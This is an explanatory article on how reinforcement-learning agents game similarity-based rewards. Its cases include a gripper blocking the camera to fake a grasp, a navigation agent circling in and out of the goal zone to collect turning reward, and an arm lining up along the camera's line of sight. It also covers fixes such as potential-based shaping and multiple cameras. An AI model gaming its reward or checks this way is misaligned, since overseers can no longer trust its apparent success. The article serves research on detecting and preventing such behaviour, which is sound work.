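# How agents game rewards based on similarity to a target state

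## What a similarity reward is and how it can be gamed

A similarity reward is a training signal that rises as the state of the world, or an agent's output, becomes more like a target. Designers use such rewards when they can show or describe the result they want, such as a tidy room, a kneeling robot or a drawing that matches a reference, but cannot easily write a rule that detects it. An agent may learn to resemble the target without achieving the result the designers want, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming the reward.

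These cases use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write the return as a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. They point out that if the reward measured only visible clutter, the robot might hide things under tables and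 in the wrong cabinets.

A designer can show the target state in a photograph, a recorded demonstration or a reference drawing, or describe it in words. In image-goal navigation, which Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) study in *OVRL-v2*, the agent receives a photograph taken somewhere in a building and has to find the spot. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to kneel using only the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". A photograph includes details irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting and camera angle, while a phrase leaves many details unspecified. With either kind of target, the designer needs a formula that expresses similarity as a number.

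### Three ways to measure likeness

The most common formula compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text. Write φ(s) for the embedding of the current state s and φ(g) for the embedding of the target g. The reward can then be their cosine similarity:

r(s) = φ(s)·φ(g) / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖φ(g)‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the current state, φ(s), and the target state, φ(g). It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some designers use the negative distance as the reward instead, r(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two rewards rank states in the same order and differ only in how steeply they rise.

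CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to apply the cosine formula to goals described in words. It is an early vision-language model, a model that processes images and text together, and its image encoder and text encoder map into one shared space. CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images. Training raises each image's similarity to its own caption relative to its similarity to the other captions in the batch, and does the same for each caption across the images. Afterwards, a picture of a kneeling robot should be closer to the words for kneeling than to unrelated words. But because training depends only on these relative similarities, it doesn't set what score a finished task should get or how much lower a nearly finished one should score.

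A different approach compares structure. A scene graph describes a scene as objects (nodes) and relations between them (edges), for instance "mug on shelf". If E(g) is the set of relations in the target and E(s) the set in the current scene, a simple matching score is the share of target relations that hold:

r(s) = |E(s) ∩ E(g)| / |E(g)|

Suppose the target is a mug on the shelf, a book beside the mug and a closed drawer. A scene with the mug and book in place and the drawer open scores 2/3. This version ignores anything extra in the scene. To penalize extras, the designer can divide by the number of relations that appear in either graph. In both versions, a program must first extract the graph from the camera image and decide which object in the scene corresponds to which object in the target.

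The remaining family trains a classifier to judge likeness. A discriminator is a network that receives a state and outputs D(s), its estimate of the probability that the state comes from the target examples and not from the agent. The reward is often the log-probability:

r(s) = log D(s)

The reward log D(s), where D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that state s is a target example, is close to 0 when the discriminator is nearly certain that it has a target example and strongly negative when it is nearly certain that it does not. Some methods use −log(1 − D(s)), which is never negative. The sign can by itself affect episode length, since negative rewards can favour short episodes and positive rewards can favour long ones. Training keeps updating the discriminator on the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward for a given state can change as the agent improves. A goal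 classifier is a similar model that learns to tell images of success from other images.

All of these scores are based on only part of the world, such as pixels, a list of relations or the features a classifier has learned. Two states that match in that part get the same score, even if only one is a success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. An evaluator maps many different behaviours to one score, and training pushes the agent towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

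### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward on which the agent trains. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one of these rewards. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

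J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner values the second outcome twice as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair even though the proxy omits the kitchen.

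Such safe pairs are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are allowed, a pair can be unhackable only if the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them is constant. By that standard, almost every similarity reward is hackable. Hackable means only that hacking is possible, though, and a training run may never find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

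To test whether an agent has hacked its reward, we can check whether the reward is high or rising while a separate measure of the intended outcome, one not used in training, is not. Skalse and colleagues sketch the typical pattern, in which the true reward and the proxy both rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Tracking both measures throughout training gives better evidence than comparing them once at the end, because it shows when they diverged. If only final scores are available, whether the reward is high has to be judged against what a real success earns.

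The test separates hacking from two other kinds of failure. In the first, the reward is too flat or too noisy to learn from, so the agent fails without exploiting anything. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to reward an agent for driving a car up a hill in MountainCar, a standard exercise with very plain graphics. The score peaked in roughly the right place but was so uneven elsewhere that they could not train a successful agent. When they drew the hill and car with realistic textures and adjusted the score with a second phrase describing the scene without the goal, agents reached 100% success under most settings of that adjustment.

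An agent can also learn the right thing and then fail in new surroundings. Yadav and colleagues tested their navigation agents in buildings the agents had never seen, and sorted the failures by hand. In some, the agent had stopped at a place that looked very like the goal photograph but was somewhere else. This resembles gaming a similarity reward, but it was a recognition mistake. The training reward came from the simulator's exact record of the agent's position, so stopping at the wrong place would have earned no bonus. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal once conditions change, among the terms closely related to reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation can be told apart from reward hacking by checking whether the faulty behaviour earned reward during training.

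### Why a look-alike can win

An agent can game a similarity reward even if the score is highest at the true goal, because a look-alike (a state that resembles completion but leaves the task undone) may be easier to reach. Suppose that true completion scores 0.80, the look-alike scores 0.78, and plain failure scores 0.30. An agent that attempts the task succeeds 20% of the time, while one that aims for the look-alike reaches it 95% of the time.

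| What the agent aims for | Expected reward | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.40 | 20% of attempts |
| The look-alike | 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.756 | never |

Switching to the look-alike raises the proxy reward from 0.40 to 0.756 and lowers true success from 20% to zero, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. An agent that always completed the task would earn 0.80, but training has to reach that point from a 20% success rate. With success rate p, honest attempts earn 0.30 + 0.50p, which exceeds 0.756 only when p passes about 91%. Improving from 20% to 25% adds 0.025, whereas switching adds 0.356. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that some known hacks are not optimal under the proxy, and that training often settles on suboptimal behaviour.

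The problem comes mainly from the look-alike's score combined with how easy it is to reach, rather than from the narrow gap between 0.80 and 0.78. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn more reward on average only when the look-alike scores below about 0.41.

Designers often respond by binarising the reward, giving 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. With a threshold of 0.79, the honest policy in the example gets 0.20 and the look-alike gets nothing. At 0.75, the look-alike gets 0.95 and the honest policy still gets 0.20, a worse ratio than before binarising. The fix works only if the scorer rates true successes above look-alikes reliably enough for a threshold to separate them.

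*VLAW* (2026), a study of robot learning, used a vision-language model as its reward model. The model watched 16 frames of each attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded. When asked for a plain yes or no, it passed too many failures. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8, and false positives (failures counted as successes) fell substantially. They checked this against human labels on only 40 attempts. Because those attempts already existed, the check does not show whether the threshold would still work after a policy had trained against it for a long time.

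*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which examines noise in rewards from vision-language models, reports that false positives hurt learning more than false negatives did in its experiments. The example above suggests a reason. A false negative withholds some reward the agent has earned, while a false positive rewards a state other than the target, which the agent can then pursue instead.

### Payment at every step

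So far, each attempt has received one score at the end. Many systems instead give a reward at every time step, because an agent learns slowly when it gets no feedback until the end. This lets the agent collect unearned reward through repetition. If the reward is the similarity score itself, an agent that hovers near the target for 100 steps at 0.78 collects 78 points before discounting, while one that ends the episode by finishing the task in 20 steps collects at most 16. Rewarding only improvement also fails if the agent can undo its progress without penalty and then make it again.

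Yadav and colleagues encountered this problem. They first trained their navigation agent with a reward that Al-Halah and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The agent earned 5 points for stopping within one metre of the goal and another 5 for stopping while facing it. At each step, it also earned a little for getting closer and lost 0.01 to encourage speed. It earned reward for turning towards the goal too, but only within one metre of it.

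The agent learned to keep moving in and out of the circle instead of stopping. It entered, turned to face the goal and collected the reward for turning. Then it left, turned away outside the circle, where there was no penalty for doing so, and came in again. Angles are measured in radians, so a half turn earns about 3.14 points, and four visits with a half turn each earn more than the 10 points for finishing. Episodes could last 1,000 steps, which left time for many visits. The reward already used the simulator's true distances and angles rather than image comparisons, so a better measure of closeness would not have helped. The fault was that the agent could collect the turning reward repeatedly without a penalty to offset it.

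After about 300 million steps of training, the reward rose sharply while success and path efficiency in unseen buildings fell steeply. Poor generalisation could in principle explain this, since the reward was measured in training buildings and success in new ones. But a plotted route shows the agent repeatedly crossing the circle's edge, and the same network kept improving under a corrected reward. Taking the best checkpoint from each run, success was 76.5% with the old reward and 82.0% with the new one. Those figures understate the damage because choosing the best checkpoint leaves out the collapse. A smaller network succeeded about equally often with either reward, 60.6% with the old and 59.9% with the new. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier work missed the loophole because it appears only when training is large enough.

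Their correction draws on potential-based shaping, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in that score: a gain when it rises and an equal charge when it falls. Take a closed loop of n steps that starts at s₀ and returns there, so that sₙ = s₀. Without discounting, the payments add up to

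[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = 0.

When the reward at each step is the change in similarity score, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total reward is the final score minus the first. If the scores around a loop run 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and back to 0.3, the agent gains 0.2 twice and then loses 0.4, for a total of zero. If the designer had rewarded gains and ignored losses, each lap would have given the agent a reward of 0.4.

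With discounting, the reward for a step from s to s′ becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the discounted total over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). A single loop may then leave a small remainder. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that individual steps around a loop may give a reward, but no policy can raise its total return by looping. If the potential is 0 in every state that ends an episode, the discounted total for the episode is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

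Yadav and colleagues applied the idea by defining the angle to the goal as π, the largest possible value, everywhere outside the circle. The agent now gains reward by entering the circle and by turning towards the goal, and it loses all of that reward if it leaves. They left the discount factor out of the formula, so an agent that discounts future rewards still values a gain now more than an equal loss a few steps later. The agents in their experiments did not exploit this difference.

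Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, isolated the effect of leaving out the penalty for moving away from the target. Their agents had to cross small grid worlds, seeing only the squares near them. One bonus rewarded agents for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise them for increasing it. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever earns about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. With this bonus, agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs and, once trained, looped in almost every episode. Agents given the same distance signal in potential-based form learned the task in most runs.

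The guarantee covers which policy is best, but little of what happens during training. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings, 3 of 10 runs with a potential based on the shortest path also got stuck in loops and never learned. They suspected the small positive reward that a negative potential produces at every step, but 2 of 10 runs still failed after they reversed the sign, so the cause remains unknown. In a world with lava, where their potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, falling into the lava brought an immediate gain. Dying could never be the best policy overall, but early in training 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

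*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* proposes a blunter fix for repetition, which is to give a single reward when the similarity score passes a high threshold. The designer sets this threshold from known successes. The agent can still be rewarded for a false positive, but only once.

Potential-based shaping doesn't solve the problem of look-alikes either. If the agent in the earlier example starts at a score of 0.30 and earns only the undiscounted change in similarity, it gets 0.50 for reaching the goal and 0.48 for reaching the look-alike, and the look-alike policy keeps its full lead of 0.356 in expected reward. If the designer instead sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, as the theorem requires, the total shaping reward is the same for both endings, and another reward is needed to distinguish them.

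## A robot arm that lines up with its target in the camera's view

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of an agent exploiting a camera's viewpoint. A robot being trained through human judgment to grasp objects learned to block the camera's view of an object with its gripper. On video this looked like a grasp, although the gripper was not holding anything.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains the training method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by scoring the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on that score. If the judges cannot estimate depth in the video, they will approve of a gripper that only overlaps the object on screen. The network then learns to score that image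 highly, and the agent learns to produce it.

OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the judges to estimate. The post includes an animation of the behaviour but no information on how often it occurred or how much the lines helped. The paper by Christiano and colleagues, which later writers often cite as the source of the story, has no grasping task. Its simulated robots hop, run, swim, balance poles and reach for a dot.

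### A vision-language model as the judge

In 2025, three Stanford students tested whether the same thing would happen with a vision-language model in place of the human judges. They used FetchReach, a standard simulated exercise in which a robot arm must move its gripper to a red sphere. The Farama Foundation, which publishes the exercise, counts an attempt as a success if the gripper is within 0.05 metres of the target. The exercise also offers a reward equal to the negative of the three-dimensional distance between the gripper and the target.

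The students replaced that reward with a score from Gemma-3, a 27-billion-parameter model. Gemma-3 received an image of the scene, along with example images and their scores, and wrote out a number, so the score was not a distance between embeddings.

The students contributed to the problem through their instructions to Gemma-3. They asked it for the negative distance in pixels between the gripper and the sphere, so even a perfect answer would have measured closeness in the image rather than in the room. They also told it that if the sphere was not visible, it must be behind the gripper, and so the gripper was probably close to it. That inference fails whenever the gripper is well in front of the sphere.

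Before training, the students compared Gemma-3's scores with the true distances. When the gripper and sphere lay in a plane parallel to the image, the correlation between the score and true closeness was 0.6. When they lay along a line away from the camera, it was about −0.2. At random positions it was 0.1, which suggests that the score would be a poor guide for an arm free to move in every direction. This check needed no training, whereas training an arm on these scores took about 35 hours.

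### Why one image leaves depth open

Simple geometry explains much of this. Let X and Y be a point's horizontal and vertical offsets from the centre of the camera's view, and let Z be its distance in front of the camera. The point appears in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same positive number leaves u and v unchanged, so every point on a straight line out from the camera falls on the same pixel.

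Suppose f is 500 and the sphere is at (0.10, 0.05, 1.00), in metres, so it appears at pixel (50, 25). A gripper at (0.08, 0.04, 0.80) appears at the same pixel, but it is 20 centimetres from the sphere, four times the distance allowed for success. A gripper at (0.14, 0.05, 1.00) is 4 centimetres from the sphere, which counts as a success, but it appears 20 pixels away. If the reward is the negative of the pixel distance, the first position therefore gets the maximum reward of 0 and the second gets −20.

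Unlike single points, real objects offer some clues about their depth. The gripper looks 25% larger at 0.80 metres from the camera than at 1.00 metre, and shadows may also show where it is. A model could use these clues, but it does not need them to answer a question about pixel distance.

### What the trained arm did

After training, the students tested the arm on 100 random target positions, and it succeeded in 7% of attempts. More than 80% of the final gripper positions fell in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the sphere. The camera looked across the scene at 45 degrees, so errors in depth appeared as equal errors along the two horizontal axes, with a correlation of 0.90.

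The students describe this as reward hacking, and the low success rate fits that description. They say the arm earned high scores from Gemma-3 but don't report the scores, so we have only their word for half of the usual test for reward hacking. It's also unclear what the arm learned to exploit. A pixel-distance reward doesn't change along the camera's line of sight, so it gives an arm that has lined up with the sphere no information for correcting its depth. In that case, the arm stops wherever it happens to line up.

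The instruction about hidden spheres could have created a stronger incentive to move towards the camera. A gripper nearer the camera looks larger and hides the sphere from a wider range of positions, so this might have been an easy way to earn a high score. If the arm exploited this, its final positions should cluster on the camera's side of the sphere. In their written results, the students describe a line through the sphere but don't compare the two sides.

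### Scoring from the front and the side

To fix the problem, the students scored half of their parallel training environments from the front and half from the side. They call this randomising the camera, although they used only two views. If the policy can't tell which camera is in use, it does best by choosing positions that score well on average across both.

In the example above, we can add a second camera one metre to the side of the sphere, pointing straight at it:

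| Gripper | True distance | Front score | Side score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lined up but too near the front camera | 20 cm | 0 | −98 | −49 |
| Slightly to one side of the sphere | 4 cm | −20 | 0 | −10 |

With the front camera alone, the miss scores higher. With both cameras, the success does.

Success in the students' experiment rose from 7% to 41%, and the obvious line of final positions disappeared. The arm still failed in most attempts, but 95% of all attempts ended within 12 centimetres of the sphere. Many of the failures were therefore near misses, which imprecise scores could explain. In the example, the 5 centimetres allowed for success cover about 25 pixels, so a scorer with larger errors cannot reliably distinguish a success from a near miss.

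The evidence is thin, partly because the students studied the exploit in only one environment and, they say, long training times limited the number of runs. Testing 100 targets shows how one trained policy behaves, but not how much the result would vary between training runs. Their discussion also gives the success rate with one camera as 0% instead of 7%. They describe the correlations between horizontal and vertical errors as near zero but print them as 0.39 and −0.49. These figures cannot both be right if the horizontal errors have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, because the vertical error could not then rise so strongly with one and fall so strongly with the other.

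None of this undermines the geometric explanation, and the jump from 7% to 41% is large. The students had also solved FetchReach with a conventional reward, so the task was learnable. But the rates are best treated as approximate. The students expected CLIP to have the same weakness, but they trained the arm only against models that write out a score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a policy exploits a visual reward under better-controlled conditions, though the robot's mistake there was to act on the wrong object.

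### Later tests with several cameras

Later researchers have tried additional cameras on other tasks, but they mostly measured accuracy or task performance rather than whether an agent's positions cluster along the camera's line of sight. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the students' remedy in *MVR*. They trained simulated humanoids with the ordinary task reward plus a bonus for videos that matched a written description. They filmed each recorded episode from one of four directions, chosen at random, so they needed no more video than with a single fixed camera.

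In a difficult sitting task, where the maximum return was 1,000, policies trained with one of the two side cameras averaged 659 and 724, while those trained with one of the other two cameras averaged 528 and 452. Luo and colleagues explain that the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side. The Stanford arm had the same problem with depth. Policies trained with random camera directions averaged 757, but each average comes from three runs with standard deviations of roughly 110 to 210, so their lead over the better side camera means little. In a running task, one fixed camera did better than random directions, 875 against 749. Random directions are useful when the designer does not know which camera is best, but they can do worse than a good fixed camera.

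How a designer combines the views also matters. *Grounded World Model* (2026) reports that averaging the scores from two cameras corrected an error caused by one camera's limited view. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that averaging made results worse when they tested Robometer, a model that scores a robot's progress from video, on 30 recorded attempts to pick up a cube. Its correlation was 0.788 with the best single camera, 0.434 after averaging in the worst camera, and 0.501 after averaging all five.

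Tu and colleagues then adapted Robometer to process images from two cameras together and gave it the cameras' positions. Such a model can use one view to interpret the other, for instance to tell whether a cube is resting on another cube or standing behind it. Across four simulated tasks, its error in estimating progress was 41–69% lower than the error from scoring each view separately and averaging the scores. They trained each version only once. They also haven't yet used the scores to train a robot, so they haven't shown that the joint scorer is harder for a policy to exploit.

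*RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) used the same family of simulated arms as the Stanford students, but the task was to pick up a cube. It averaged CLIP-style scores from six cameras. The six scores for a single moment differed substantially, and their average changed more smoothly over an attempt than the score from one camera. Agents with all six cameras still failed to learn the task from a single description of the final goal, but they learned it when each stage had its own description. The extra cameras therefore did not make up for an uninformative goal.

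### Occlusion, contact and force

Several views can also help when something blocks a camera. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their reward model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 151 attempts (83.9%) correctly with one view and 167 (92.8%) with several. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to cases where a hand covered the object in one view but not in another. These were fixed recordings, though, and a policy in training could learn to trigger the kinds of mistakes that remained.

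Another camera helps only if it has a clear view. When a gripper closes around a small object, its fingers may hide the contact from every camera around the table. A camera on the gripper can show some of what they miss. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a reward model with such a camera and estimates the model's confidence, since the model's predictions get worse when something blocks the view. A designer could use that estimate to withhold reward when the target is out of sight. The Stanford students' instructions instead treated a hidden sphere as a sign of success.

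Contact is difficult to judge even with a clear view. Two cameras in different places can in principle fix the position of a point, because their lines of sight meet only there. But in the example above, a one-millimetre gap covers half a pixel, so a gripper touching an object looks almost the same as one a millimetre away. Ateş and colleagues report that their scores can become ambiguous at this stage, because vision-language models are weak at fine spatial reasoning.

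Images may not show how much force a robot applies. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, because a person watching the robot cannot see them directly. A scorer that receives only images has the same limitation. It may give the same score to a gripper that holds a cup gently and one that is about to crack it, although a force sensor could tell them apart.

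Designers can also check for a physical consequence of success. In their simulator, Ateş and colleagues counted a grasp only if the gripper was within 2.5 centimetres of the cube and the cube stayed at least 2 centimetres above the table for two steps in a row. A gripper that hovered between the camera and a cube on the table would fail that test, even if it looked like a grasp on camera.

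## Goals described in words and scored by CLIP

A simulator can check whether a cube is 2 centimetres above a table, but there is no simple formula for whether a humanoid robot is sitting in the lotus position. For goals like this, Rocamonde and colleagues described the goal in a sentence and used CLIP to score how closely pictures of the robot matched it. Most of their robots learned the intended pose. Agents exploited CLIP more clearly in later work, where the sentences described sequences of actions.

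### From a sentence to a reward

CLIP embeds the sentence describing the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", once, because it doesn't change during training. The simulator renders an image of each step, and CLIP embeds these images in batches. The reward for each step is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the sentence's, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses this reward to adjust the policy.

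Each episode lasted 100 steps, so the robot earned the most reward by getting into the pose quickly and staying there. CLIP scored each picture separately, which suits a pose but ignores the order of events.

Rocamonde and colleagues also had to remove a rule from the simulator that could have taught the agent its task without CLIP. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Longer episodes then earn more, so any positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up, and even a meaningless score would seem to work. With the rule removed, the agent could learn only from CLIP.

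### What the humanoid learned

The researchers tried eight poses. For each one, they trained four robots from different random starting points and picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One researcher then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at five poses: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It succeeded 64% of the time at placing its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

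This procedure is a fair test for gaming because it selects the policies that earned the most reward. If a robot could easily have scored high without kneeling, the selected policy might well have done so. However, one of the researchers did the judging, and the team acknowledges that its evaluation was basic and possibly biased.

They suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or impossible for this robot because its feet are round. They also suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish the other two difficult poses from ordinary standing, which looks much the same. If so, a standing robot may earn almost full reward wherever it puts its arms. To tell whether this was gaming, we would need to compare the trained robot's score with that of a robot whose arms really are crossed. They do not report this comparison.

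The size of the CLIP model mattered a great deal. Robots trained with the largest of four models knelt in 100% of episodes, while those trained with the three smaller ones never did. Yet the scores themselves improved gradually with size. Rocamonde and colleagues measured this with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training an agent. For a goal that is either met or not, it is

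D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between CLIP's score and a label of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The distance is 0 if the correlation is perfect and about 0.71 if there is none. It fell smoothly as the models grew, so it gave little warning of where success would jump from 0% to 100%. A correlation across many pictures can also hide a single high-scoring look-alike, which may be all an agent needs.

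The robot knelt in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours. Making the colours of the robot and background more realistic raised this to 91%, and also improving the camera position raised it to 100%.

### Adding a sentence for the ordinary scene

A picture's embedding also reflects things like the background and lighting, so the cosine can change even when the robot's pose doesn't. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to reduce this effect with goal-baseline regularisation, which uses a second sentence, the baseline, to describe the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task, the baseline was "a humanoid robot".

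Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the current picture, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1. The closest point to s on the straight line through b and g is

proj(s) = b + [(s − b)·(g − b) / ‖g − b‖²] (g − b).

The reward is

r(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²,

where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine. At α = 1, only the position along the line matters.

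The effect is easier to see if we write e for s − proj(s), the part of the embedding that lies off the line. Because e is perpendicular to the line, the reward becomes

r(s) = 1 − ½‖proj(s) − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖e‖².

Raising α therefore reduces the penalty for differences off the line and leaves the penalty along the line unchanged. At α = 0.5, the penalty off the line is a quarter of its original size.

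For example, suppose embeddings have just three coordinates. The first runs from standing to kneeling, the second represents what the two sentences have in common, and the third represents everything else, such as lighting. Let b = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Any point (x, y, z) then projects to (x, 0.8, 0).

| Picture | Embedding | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, normal lighting | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
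| Kneeling, strange lighting | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Halfway down, normal lighting | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.82 |
| Collapsed with legs folded | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.872 | 0.968 | 1 |

With the ordinary cosine, a robot halfway down in normal lighting scores higher than one kneeling in strange lighting. The kneeling robot scores slightly higher at α = 0.5 and clearly higher at α = 1. But the collapsed robot also benefits. Its folded legs put it at the same point along the line as a kneeling robot, and the only sign that something is wrong lies off the line, which the reward doesn't measure at α = 1.

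The method can therefore remove features unrelated to the difference between the two sentences, often including lighting, but not misleading features that lie along that difference, such as folded legs. It can also remove useful information, so Rocamonde and colleagues left α adjustable.

In their kneeling task, regularisation brought CLIP's scores closer to human labels, especially with the smaller models. But all five successful poses were learned without regularisation (α = 0). For the three poses that failed, α = 0.2 made little difference, and 0.4 and 0.6 made performance worse.

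### A score that gives no direction

The Stanford students whose robot arm lined up with its target in the camera's view also tested CLIP in a grid world. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square in a five-by-five grid whose outer squares were walls. The goal sentence was "grid with red triangle on top of green square", and the baseline sentence described a grid containing both shapes.

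The students made a heat map of CLIP's score for every position and direction the agent could face. The goal scored highest, but all the other positions scored between about 0.53 and 0.58, so the score gave the agent little indication of whether it was getting closer. The agent moved about at random and never learned the task, but it did not game the reward. With the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, an agent solved the task easily.

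The flat scores may be only part of the explanation. The agent received a score at every step, and in the standard version of this exercise, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. If the students kept that rule, wandering could have earned more in total than finishing.

In a world with few possible states, a designer can score all of them before training and check the heat map for false positives. The students also used their map as a lookup table, which cut training time from more than 10 hours to minutes.

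### Rewards for the wrong actions

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* examined longer tasks in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent crosses rooms, jumping over enemies and collecting keys. In a Minigrid task, it has to touch objects in a given order. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, it gathers materials and tries to mine a diamond. The agent received written instructions one at a time, such as "climb down the middle ladder". The researchers adapted CLIP to each game with examples of expert play and used it in two reward models. Pixl2R scored only the current picture, while ELLM- scored changes over recent steps.

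In all three games, agents with either reward did worse than agents without a CLIP reward. In Minigrid, for example, they scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 without CLIP. These scores combine the agent's success rates on individual instructions.

To find out why, the researchers altered matching pairs of videos and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps and cut out a step. The reward models still gave these pairs high scores. During training in Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. Unlike the agent in the grid world, these agents gamed the reward. They tended to repeat easy movements that earned it, such as walking in a particular direction, instead of attempting difficult jumps.

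In Crafter, the agents did poorly even though about 98% of the pairs that the reward models accepted in testing were correct. A learning agent reaches situations that expert examples do not cover, and the reward models can make many more mistakes there.

### Comparing false positives with false negatives

To control the errors, the researchers then built artificial reward models that used the game's internal records instead of CLIP. One model left out a chosen percentage of the rewards for completing instructions. Another gave all of those rewards, plus a one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering a chosen percentage of the map. Agents did worse with these false positives than with the missing rewards. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because 10% of the locations on a map may be a much larger number than 10% of the instructions.

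A second experiment used the first three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in the table below also received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so it is higher when an agent learns sooner.

| Instruction rewards | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Accurate | 0.608 | 100% |
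| Also given near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Given in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The researchers treat giving no instruction rewards as the extreme case of false negatives. Compared with accurate rewards, giving none lowered the learning score by 0.058, while rewarding places near the targets as well as the targets themselves lowered it by 0.425. An agent falling off a ledge could reach some of those nearby places. When the rewards did not depend on the order of the instructions, agents kept trying to follow the last one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key.

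The exploration bonus affects this comparison. Without the bonus, agents never reached the exit if they had no instruction rewards, but always did if they had accurate ones. False negatives can therefore do serious harm when the agent has nothing else to learn from.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why false positives might be worse. It treats the similarity reward as an estimate, h(s), of how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. The true maximum is V*(s). If the agent trains on a reward that includes h, the maximum changes to Ṽ*(s). Using a 2021 result by Cheng and colleagues, the paper limits the error that h can introduce to a constant times the sum of two totals, both of which discount later steps:

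- V*(s) − h(s), added up along the path of the best policy
- h(s) − Ṽ*(s), added up along the path of the agent's current policy

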